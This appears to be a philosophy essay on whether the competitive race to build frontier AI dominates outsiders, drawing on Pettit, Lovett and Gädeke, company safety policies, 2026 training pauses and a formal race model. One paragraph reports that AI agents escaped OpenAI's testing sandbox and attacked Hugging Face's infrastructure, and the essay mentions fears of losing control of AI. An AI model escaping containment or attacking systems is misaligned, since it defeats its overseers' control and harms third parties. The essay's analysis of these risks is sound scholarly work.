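# Domination without a single dominator in the AI race

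## What it means for a race to dominate people outside it

Domination, in political philosophy, means being subject to power that others hold over you and that you cannot control, whether or not they use it. Slavery is the standard example, and since the 1990s philosophers have also applied the idea to marriages, workplaces, medical care and the treatment of migrants. It is harder to apply to the competition among companies and states to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI), because no single competitor controls how it will turn out. Most of the people whom the competition may affect have no part in it, and theories of domination disagree about whether those people are dominated and therefore about who, if anyone, is answerable to them.

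A woman who works for none of the AI companies, owns no shares in them and has no vote in the countries where they operate may think they are going too fast. If she complains to one company, it can reply that it would gladly slow down but its rivals would not, and the rivals can give her the same answer. Employees of the leading AI companies said roughly this in a public statement in July 2026. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes the statement's central claim that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the number of signatories at 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the text. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes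 the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if all held back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms, each able to verify that the others had stopped.

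Even if all of this is true, the woman still has nobody to address. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, did not accept the race as an excuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying of Anthropic and OpenAI, "Neither company is acting responsibly." But unlike Coxon, who had a job to give up, the woman has nothing to withdraw.

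A racer is a firm or state that competes to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. An outsider is a person exposed to the race who has no vote, ownership or contract through which to influence a racer. The philosopher Dorothea Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, uses "social structures" to mean patterned norms and practices, formal or informal, that shape how people deal with one another. In the AI race, these structures would include company law, investors' expectations, and governments' belief that falling behind is dangerous.

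### Power that nobody uses

Much of the modern argument about domination starts from a kindly slaveholder. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the law lets a well-meaning master treat his slaves more or less as he pleases. He could start whipping them on a whim, but for the most part he leaves them alone. If freedom is simply the absence of interference, his slaves are free to the extent that he leaves them alone, and freer than the slaves of a brutal master. A slave even becomes freer as he gets better at keeping on his master's good side. Many people find these conclusions hard to accept. The slave has learned to cope with his master's power, but that power is exactly as great as it was before. Frederick Douglass, who had been a slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

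Neo-republicans, the philosophers who revived the Roman idea that a free person is one without a master, conclude that the capacity to interfere is what matters. One of their examples is an empire that rules a colony unilaterally but governs it little, and still has the colonists in its power. Joseph Priestley said of the American colonies that a people able to make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. A colony is probably a closer model for the AI race than an individual master is, since the dominating party is an organisation and most of its subjects will never meet anyone who belongs to it.

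Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts an agent as interfering in someone's choice if it removes an option, replaces it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresents it, or credibly threatens any of these. To dominate someone, an agent need only be able to interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but lets her say whatever she likes at election time. The worker has what Pettit calls latitude, but she still speaks by the employer's permission. So an AI company may dominate an outsider even if it has not interfered with her so far and has good intentions.

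Domination is also distinct from harm. A husband with legal power over his wife dominates her whether or not he is violent. Violence makes her worse off, but as Gädeke argues, the standards by which we judge that lie outside the idea of domination. Similarly, a company might dominate millions of people without ever injuring anyone, and an AI accident could injure many people whom nobody dominated.

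Domination is also different from risk, though the two are easy to confuse in the case of AI. Pettit separates what is possible *for* an agent who already exists from the possibility *that* such an agent might come to exist. If someone can interfere with you now if they choose, they dominate you, however unlikely they are to do it. If someone might one day acquire that ability, you face possible domination, and how much it should worry you depends on how probable it is. Much of what people fear from the race is that some company or government will gain a power that no one has today. On Pettit's account, this fear, even if well founded, does not show that anyone dominates outsiders now.

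Some philosophers reject the emphasis on capacity. Marilyn Friedman, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), would reserve the word for actual or attempted interference, partly because almost everyone is able to interfere with somebody. In Corey Katz's example, Columbus sails along the coast of the Americas but never lands, and it would be odd to call this European domination. Neo-republicans reply that people who avoid interference by flattering the powerful, or by keeping out of their sight, are still under their power. That seems the better starting point for outsiders, whose complaint is that they should not have to wait for the harm. But the worry behind Friedman's proposal remains. If every strong neighbour is a dominator, domination is unavoidable in social life and hardly worth complaining about. Philosophers call this "cheap domination",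 and any argument that racers dominate outsiders has to avoid it.

Bad weather is the other boundary case. A storm can destroy a house as thoroughly as an army can, but the owner has nobody to resent, because a complaint of domination is always about how people treat other people. The AI race differs from a storm because people started it, pay for it and write its rules. Talk of a race that nobody can stop comes close to ignoring this difference, so it can't be right as it stands. But the fact that people are behind the race doesn't show that anyone dominates anyone by racing. Drivers cause a traffic jam, for example, without dominating the person stuck in it.

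### Being responsible and having to answer

An agent can hold power over someone without dominating her, as in an example that the encyclopedia's entry on republicanism borrows from Pettit. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return them only on at least twenty-four hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, and sometimes he will. But his power over her is not arbitrary, because he holds the keys on her instructions and is accountable to her for what he does with them. Accountability is a duty to answer to particular people who can demand reasons and impose consequences. A company that is accountable to its shareholders is not on that ground accountable to anyone else.

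Being responsible for something is looser than having to answer to someone for it. Gädeke, in *Who Should Fight Domination?*, argues that everyone who occupies a position within a structure of domination shares a political responsibility for it, including the dominators, the people whose ordinary conduct keeps the structure going, and the dominated. Bystanders who play no part in it have a more limited responsibility to support the struggle against it. This does not settle who has to answer to whom. A slave, for example, may share responsibility for undermining slavery, but it would be grotesque to say that he owes his master an account of how the work is going. Similarly, an AI developer may feel responsible for the effects of its products, publish a safety policy and spend heavily on research, and outsiders may still have no way to make it explain itself or change course.

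Republicans disagree about whether the people subject to a power must control it. Pettit and many others hold that power stops being arbitrary when those people control it, directly or indirectly. Frank Lovett thinks it is enough that effective rules known to everyone concerned reliably constrain the power, whoever wrote them. On Lovett's view, a well-enforced law could free outsiders from domination by a racer even if they had no say in it.

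### Agents only, or structures too

Pettit and Lovett both hold that only agents dominate. In Lovett's phrase, to suffer domination is to have a master, but the master need not be a single human being. It can be a company or a state, because its members have organised themselves to form shared aims and act on them. Laws, markets and customs still matter a great deal, since an agent's power to interfere with another usually comes from them. Alexander Bryan reports in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Pettit and Lovett think they can capture all this without a separate concept of structural domination. Critics call their position the facilitation view, because it holds that structures can help agents dominate but cannot be dominators. The view is attractive because it directs complaints of domination at someone who could, at least in principle, hear them and act differently.

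Other philosophers think the search for a master overlooks much of what people object to. Nineteenth-century labour republicans pointed out that a worker with no land or tools could turn down any particular employer, but not all of them. Before she signs a contract, no particular employer has power over her, but she is already not free to live without one. Gädeke extends this idea by arguing that shared norms can disempower a person who faces no particular dominator, and Rafeeq Hasan does so by arguing, in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021), that institutions such as slavery themselves dominate.

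The dispute matters to the outsider because it affects whom she can hold responsible and what would help her. If a racer dominates her, she can name it, and she knows roughly what would help. Republicans aim to curb the master's power or reduce other people's dependence on him, rather than to improve his character. Lovett denies that self-regulation by the powerful reduces domination at all, so on his view a racer's voluntary restraint would not make her less dominated. If the structure dominates her, it may not help to curb one racer or even to replace all of them with kinder ones, because the same pressures would act on the replacements. The rules of the competition would have to change, and the people able to change them might not be racers. The agent-centred view may direct her complaint at a company that could do little about her situation, while the structural view may support the excuse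 that every company offered in the first place.

### The order of the questions

The claim that the race has no single dominator could mean three things. It could mean that nobody dominates the outsiders, and that their exposure is a misfortune or some other kind of wrong. It could mean that many agents dominate them, as a person might have several masters. Or it could mean that the dominator is a group the racers form by acting together, or the structure of the race itself. A company can dominate people without controlling the race, though people easily infer otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination points out that domination comes in degrees and does not require total power. A company that cannot stop the race may still be able to decide, at will, things that matter to people who cannot contest the decision.

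It therefore makes sense to ask first whether any one company or state has dominating power over outsiders, since that version of the complaint needs the fewest contested assumptions. If none does, or if the power of each explains only part of the outsiders' situation, the racers might still dominate them together, as a crowd can dominate someone whom none of its members could dominate alone. The next question is whether the racers can defend themselves by pointing to competition, which might restrain each of them, as it keeps a shopkeeper from charging more, or might control them all. Whether a structure can dominate by itself needs to be decided only after these questions. Even if it can't, the outsiders may have a different grievance, since Iris Marion Young argued that many people acting within accepted rules can produce an injustice that none of them intends. Under any of these verdicts,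 it still has to be settled who must answer to outsiders, for what, and whether any law, agreement or company policy in force in 2026 makes them do it.

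## Describing the AI race: who decides, who is exposed, and what one racer can change

When an AI company tells outsiders it would slow down if its rivals did, it is making a claim about what it can change alone. That claim may be only partly true, because the company can't stop its rivals but does decide how carefully to train its next model and when to release it. So before judging anyone's power over outsiders, it helps to list who takes part in the race and ask how much of the danger each could remove alone.

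### Racers, host states, suppliers and outsiders

The most publicly debated racers are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate the frontier, the other companies will struggle to catch them, and China is too far behind to threaten the American lead. Each company can change its own conduct, and a small group of people inside it decides whether to do so. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that is part of the company's governance. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects internal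 safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leadership's decisions.

The companies' host states, chiefly the United States and China, can bind several racers at once, which no company can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower progress. He prefers regulation because it covers "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", in a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But the two states also compete with each other much as companies do, which makes them racers as well as hosts in the sense used here. Alberto reports that President Trump answered the essay with "whoever wins AI wins", while Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

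Suppliers provide the chips, data centres and money that racers need. If a supplier refused a racer's order and nobody else could fill it, the racer would slow down. Otherwise, the supplier would mostly just lose a customer. Governments exploit racers' dependence on suppliers when they restrict exports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, for example, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an understanding with China on safety.

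The remaining group is the outsiders, such as a farmer in Kenya who has never dealt with an AI company. She can't change how a company trains or releases a model, and she can't avoid the consequences by declining to use it. An American voter is not strictly an outsider, though a single vote has very little influence. The dangers Amodei lists include loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption, any of which could affect people who never chose to deal with the developer.

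In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped the isolated environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) fairly objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at that forecast. The incident better supports the more modest claim that one company's testing arrangements can expose a third party to attack, even if no rival does anything.

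### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer contains that unconditional promise. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Its earlier policy aimed to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but the company now argues that the combined risk from all developers is what matters to society. It says that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose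 its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix to the policy lists what Anthropic will do in three situations. If it has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay development and deployment until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that catastrophic risk from their own models is contained, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

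Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of the policy, dated July 2026. The appendix contains no commitment to delay when competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation people usually have in mind when they talk about a race.

OpenAI's promise has a similar condition. In its April 2025 framework update, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to weaken safeguards whenever a rival does. But the third concerns overall risk, so a company could meet it while making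 its own systems more dangerous, provided that others had already made the world dangerous enough. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

Amodei's September essay fits the same pattern. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others to act. The essay links to the employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories had made the same point about slowing down alone.

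In reply, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, while Musk wrote that "Dario is right" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers because competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking competition law, but Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting. Lawyers at Holland & Knight give Amodei's concern some support. An American court could see a pacing agreement as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions protect such arrangements only in part. So even if every racer wanted to slow down, some agreements to do so would be legally risky.

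Some critics think the companies have a simpler motive. Il Foglio calls Amodei's proposal a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a constraint and gains once the state imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative adds that large companies could bear the burden of regulation and new ones could not. Both may be right about who would benefit, but a company can profit from a remedy and still be telling the truth about the pressure it is under. The criticism therefore wouldn't show that a company can slow down alone without losing ground. It is still a good reason to put little weight on what the companies say about themselves, and more on what they do when their rivals haven't agreed to any constraint.

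### Pauses without an agreement

In August 2026 OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, a kind of training in which a model improves by earning rewards for good results, for two weeks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also held back its largest planned run of this type and kept many other projects stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. Asked how long that might last, Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, gave no date, saying in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that people cannot proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. The new monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing power the work itself uses, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules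 after the Hugging Face breach*. In September OpenAI went further and paused training and testing of its most capable models.

According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic had also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, while smaller research projects continued. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It would try out a rule that researchers must wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had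 prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

These decisions count against the literal version of the excuse. Both companies said that holding back would hurt them competitively, and both then held back without an agreement. Anthropic's delay is the stronger evidence. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If they are that close, Anthropic probably did not have the significant lead its policy mentions, and probably no promise in the appendix required it to wait.

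But the pauses were short, and a company that can manage a six-week pause may not be able to manage a year-long one. OpenAI paused after its own agents had attacked another company, when carrying on as before would also have hurt it. Neither company left the race. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that both kept releasing frontier models while they slowed development, and that Anthropic had released two in November, the month of its announcement. Outsiders can't easily tell how rivals responded to the pauses.

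According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", although he adds in the sequel to his essay that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met. The events of 2026 probably show that a leading company can slow down for weeks, to its own disadvantage. Nobody seems to have found out yet what happens if one slows down for much longer than its lead.

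### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why racers might cut corners even if they all dread an accident. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and a ceiling *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference to the outcome.

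Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with *e* = 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and a team with *e* = 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so its expected payoff rises by *seε*/*µ*. But it also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *s*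 = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*).

More teams and more enmity therefore make a disaster more likely in this case. A higher *µ* makes it less likely, because it means that skill counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for races in which each team knows its own capability, and for races in which every team knows everyone's. Setting *µ* at 2 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

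| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. It can be careful and still win only if its lead is large enough, which is close to the reasoning in Anthropic's appendix. Extra teams make the race more dangerous, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, more teams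 make the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to come first. With *µ* = 10 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 0.75% with two teams to 0.04% with five.

The model can also show how much a single careful team would reduce the risk, although the paper does not do this calculation. In the worst case in the first column, five teams each choose *s* = 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team switches to total safety and the others don't react, its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, and the chance of disaster falls only to 58%. If all five switched, the chance of disaster would fall to zero.

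Armstrong and colleagues mention some of the model's omissions, such as that teams might feel different degrees of enmity, know one another's strength only roughly, or adjust their behaviour as the race goes on. Two other omissions matter more here. The model includes only one AI and one moment of danger, whereas in the actual race several companies train and release powerful systems year after year, and any of them can have an accident without being in the lead. The model also leaves out outsiders and counts a disaster only as a loss to the teams, so a team that underrates the harm to everyone else could behave worse than the equations predict.

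The assumption that safety only slows a team down is also open to challenge. Amodei argues in his second essay that careful practices win recruits, and sometimes customers, and that competitors then copy those practices. He calls this a "race to the top", and says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join his. This is one executive's account of his own company, but on the day Anthropic published its promise to admit evaluators, OpenAI made one too, which is at least an example of what he describes. It may matter that admitting evaluators is a small burden compared with a long pause.

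Finally, the pressure that the model describes comes partly from the teams' own enmity. The equations don't require a company to regard a rival's success as a catastrophe, and one that cared less about who won would choose more safety in the same race.

### Five developers and one total

A simpler example, with invented figures, shows what one racer can and can't change when several are dangerous at once. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵, or 95.10%, so the chance of a catastrophe is 4.90%. The table shows how that chance would change in various cases.

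| What the developers do | Chance of catastrophe in the year |
|---|---|
| All five carry on at 1% each | 4.90% |
| One leaves and the other four do not react | 3.94% |
| One leaves and the other four speed up, to 1.25% each | 4.91% |
| One leaves and the other four become more careful, at 0.75% each | 2.97% |
| One raises its own risk to 5% and the other four do not react | 8.74% |
| All five stop | 0% |

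If the other four developers don't react, one developer's departure lowers the total risk by almost a percentage point. But if they take over its customers and staff and hurry, so that each becomes a quarter more dangerous, its departure doesn't lower the risk. Anthropic states a similar fear in its policy, and Amodei's race to the top would be a reaction in the opposite direction. The arithmetic doesn't show which reaction is more likely, and neither does the companies' conduct in 2026, because no leading developer left that year.

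The benefit of one departure also depends on whether the developers' risks are independent. Suppose all five used the same flawed method, and in any year it would fail either for all of them or for none. The total risk would then be 1%, and it would stay at 1% if one developer left, even if the others didn't react. In practice the risks are probably only partly shared, so if the others kept their pace, one departure would reduce the total by something between zero and the reduction for independent risks.

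In the original example, each developer can expose the farmer in Kenya to a 1% chance of catastrophe on its own, and can cut that 1% to zero by stopping, whatever its rivals do. Amodei concedes as much about the real race when he writes that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". However, no developer can set the total risk alone. Each can always raise it, as in the 8.74% case, but can't bring it below what the other four produce between them.

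The excuse that competitors would carry on regardless is therefore an argument about the total risk. It may be correct, but it doesn't change the developer's own 1%. Whether it excuses a developer that stays in the race is a separate moral question. Anthropic made a similar switch in February 2026, when it stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did and began to reason about the combined risk from all developers' models. Outsiders have good reason to care about the total, since it determines their chance of being killed. But a company that takes responsibility only for the total can increase the risk it imposes on them and truthfully say that the total has hardly changed.

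In the example, the five developers could bring the total to zero if each of them stopped. They wouldn't need to meet, sign anything or trust one another, and each could stop for a different reason. Real companies would probably want the assurance about their rivals that Anthropic asks for, and a government might have to permit or impose the agreement that provided it. The developers could jointly remove the danger, but that doesn't make them a group that has decided to impose it.

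## Does any single developer or state dominate outsiders?

Of Philip Pettit's several definitions of domination, the easiest to test has three parts. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes it from a 1996 article, in which one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. This definition plainly fits a master and a slave, but it less clearly fits a company training a model in California and a farmer in Kenya whom nobody at the company has heard of.

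Republicans who write about AI have mostly been concerned with people who use it or are subject to its decisions. Hamilton discusses digital advertising and social media, and gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because targeted advertisements might otherwise give the surprise away. The algorithm hasn't interfered with him, but he adapts to what it might do, much as a slave humours his master. Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, looks at AI in health care, finance, the courts and public administration, which people can't easily avoid. If a system wrongly denies a patient treatment, she may be too ill to take a job, and she has no good way to contest the decision. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, adds that the developers and deployers of such systems have uncontrolled power over society more broadly, which would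 include outsiders. But the farmer's case differs from the patient's, because nobody in the AI race has decided anything about the farmer.

### What one developer can do now

The part of the definition about choices is the easiest to apply. Pettit thinks that power over someone is clearly objectionable when it threatens her basic liberties, the choices that people in her society need to flourish, such as moving house, making contracts and getting material resources. A cyberattack on a bank or a phone network could stop the farmer from buying seed or selling her crop, and a catastrophe that killed her would end all her choices. On Pettit's account, she needs only enough protection to look others in the eye without good reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power over her. A company that could only annoy her wouldn't give her such a reason.

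To dominate outsiders, a developer must also be able to interfere with them already, so the prospect of a company with an AI powerful enough to overthrow governments doesn't count. A leading developer's present powers are more limited. It could already use its models to break into other people's computer systems, and it decides how carefully to train, test and release the next model.

To dominate outsiders, a developer or state must also know that it has the capacity to interfere. According to Pettit, someone who has the means to interfere but doesn't know it is, strictly speaking, unable to interfere. This makes sense for a man who doesn't realise that the old gun on his wall is loaded. Applied to AI, it has the awkward implication that a developer that never tested its models for dangerous abilities would have less power over outsiders, in this sense, than one that tested them thoroughly.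 Pettit could reply that such ignorance is unlikely to last, so outsiders face probable domination, if not actual domination. In any case, the leading developers can hardly claim not to know what their models might do. They wrote their safety frameworks because they think their models could cause catastrophes.

The remaining requirement, that the developer can interfere with impunity and at will, applies differently to its two powers. Suppose a company ordered its models to break into the farmer's bank. This would be deliberate interference, but also a crime in most countries, and the people who gave the order might go to prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination quotes Pettit's view that domination persists unless "external checks" remove the option of interfering, replace it or put it "cognitively off the menu". Criminal law is probably such a check for most companies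 most of the time, though it is less reliable when the victims live abroad and can't afford lawyers.

A developer has much more discretion over how much risk to take with its next model. Where the law leaves that decision to the company, it can choose as it likes, and outsiders can't punish a bad choice until something goes wrong. A severe enough catastrophe might leave no survivors to punish it. But no developer wants its model to cause a catastrophe, so taking such risks may not count as interference, even though a company can often do so with impunity. A deliberate attack would clearly be interference, but a company couldn't carry one out with impunity.

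### Harm that nobody wants

Hamilton quotes Pettit's 1996 article, which describes interference as "a more or less intentional attempt to worsen an agent's situation of choice". In Hamilton's example, a Metro passenger unknowingly takes the favourite seat of a woman who gets on several stops later. He spoils her plan but does her no injustice. Without some condition of intent, republicans couldn't distinguish domination from bad luck, and people would have as much reason to resent a clumsy stranger as a tyrant. An AI catastrophe might seem as unintentional as the passenger's interference with the woman's plan, because the developer's executives would be hoping that it didn't happen and it might kill them too.

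One reply is that the developer knowingly imposes the risk, even though it doesn't want the harm. Pettit's recent work gives this reply some support. He says that a person can interfere with an option by raising the probability that choosing it will have a bad consequence. He also notes that his account conflicts with the view that an agent can interfere unknowingly. This suggests that an agent must know what it is doing to interfere, but perhaps need not intend the harm. If so, a developer that goes ahead with a training run knowing it carries a 1% chance of catastrophe has interfered with everyone it exposes, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

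Earlier work has also linked risk to domination. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who in 2018 slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars and threw rocks and waved guns at them. The company was testing the cars on their streets, and one had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. Google presumably did not intend to hit him, but it had deliberately put experimental cars on his street. *Imposing Risks*, an article on the ethics of exposing other people to danger, also considers whether someone who puts others at higher risk may dominate them.

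The comparison with Arizona isn't perfect. The boy runs a risk if he crosses the road and avoids it if he stays indoors, so the cars make one of his options worse. The farmer bears the risk from AI whatever she does, so it doesn't change how her options compare. But the developer may still have interfered with her choices. Suppose a ruler announced that on New Year's Day he would pick one subject in a hundred by lot and shoot them. This wouldn't change how his subjects' options compare either, but it would be very odd to say that he had left their choices alone.

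A different reply is that negligence is enough. The phrase "more or less intentional" seems to leave room for it. Alexander Bryan, in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021), takes the requirement in Pettit's *Republicanism* to concern the source of an act rather than the agent's attitude. On this reading it excludes earthquakes and people's inability to jump ten feet, but it needn't exclude a company that acts deliberately and does harm it didn't want. Hindriks goes further in *Freedom Under an Indifferent Dictator* (2017), arguing that a constraint makes someone less free if an agent is morally responsible for it. He thinks restrictions due to indifference are disrespectful, just as those due to ill will are. A developer that skipped a safety test because it didn't much care about the people at risk would then be restricting their freedom.

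This is close to how people ordinarily assign blame, but it poses a problem for a republican. To call a developer negligent, one has to know how much care it owed to outsiders. That is a moral question, and Pettit wants to identify uncontrolled power without settling such questions first. Negligence would also be too narrow a test. A developer might take every precaution anyone could reasonably ask for and still impose a large risk, because the technology was dangerous and nobody knew how to make it safe. It wouldn't be negligent in how it carried out the work, but outsiders would still be living with a danger it had chosen for them.

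A stricter republican could say that accidents fall outside domination, and there is a good case for this too. Chemical plants and airlines sometimes kill people by accident, and calling them all masters doesn't seem helpful. A grievance against a powerful company need not be about domination, and outsiders could still accuse a developer of recklessness, which is a serious charge.

However, this only deals with the accident itself. A complaint of domination is about who gets to decide, so it applies before anything has gone wrong. A frontier model may escape by accident, but the company deliberately chooses to train it and run that risk. The reply that developers knowingly impose the risk therefore seems the most convincing, though it makes the complaint more modest. The developer can expose the farmer to a chance of catastrophe at will, but it doesn't follow that it can cause one at will.

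### How small a chance counts

Gerald Gaus, a critic of Pettit, imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles during the 1990s because he enjoyed maintaining them. He never thought of firing them, and most of the people he could have killed had never heard of him. Gaus accepted that these people were a little less secure than they thought. But he found it absurd to say that they were less free, or that they became freer when the general gave up his hobby at the end of the decade.

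Frank Lovett once offered republicans a way to avoid this conclusion. He held that one agent can dominate another only if the second has to take the first into account when deciding what to do. Under this condition, the general would not count as dominating anyone, and AI developers might not either, since the farmer presumably makes her plans without thinking about them. Bryan rejects the condition. He argues that fear and flattery are common symptoms of domination, but that people can depend on someone's will without knowing it and would have reason to act differently if they found out. He thinks republicans should agree that the general made people less free, since only his own disposition constrained him.

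Bryan then uses the example to look for gaps in people's protection. The general is a threat because somebody failed to keep track of the weapons and because most countries can't stop a missile. He has less power over countries with better defences. Similarly, a developer whose models can attack computer networks may have more power over the farmer than over someone whose bank has better security and whose courts can fine the company. Neither defence would help much against an accident that killed everyone.

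Other critics think the probability of interference is what matters. *Freedom and Actual Interference* quotes Ian Carter's view that people subject to domination can count as less free because, other things being equal, they are more likely to suffer constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is widely known to beat up only the black ones. It seems strange to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can answer that he has power over all of them and that the black children are much worse off, since domination isn't the only wrong they can suffer. But a republican who says this concedes that probability matters a good deal to the victims.

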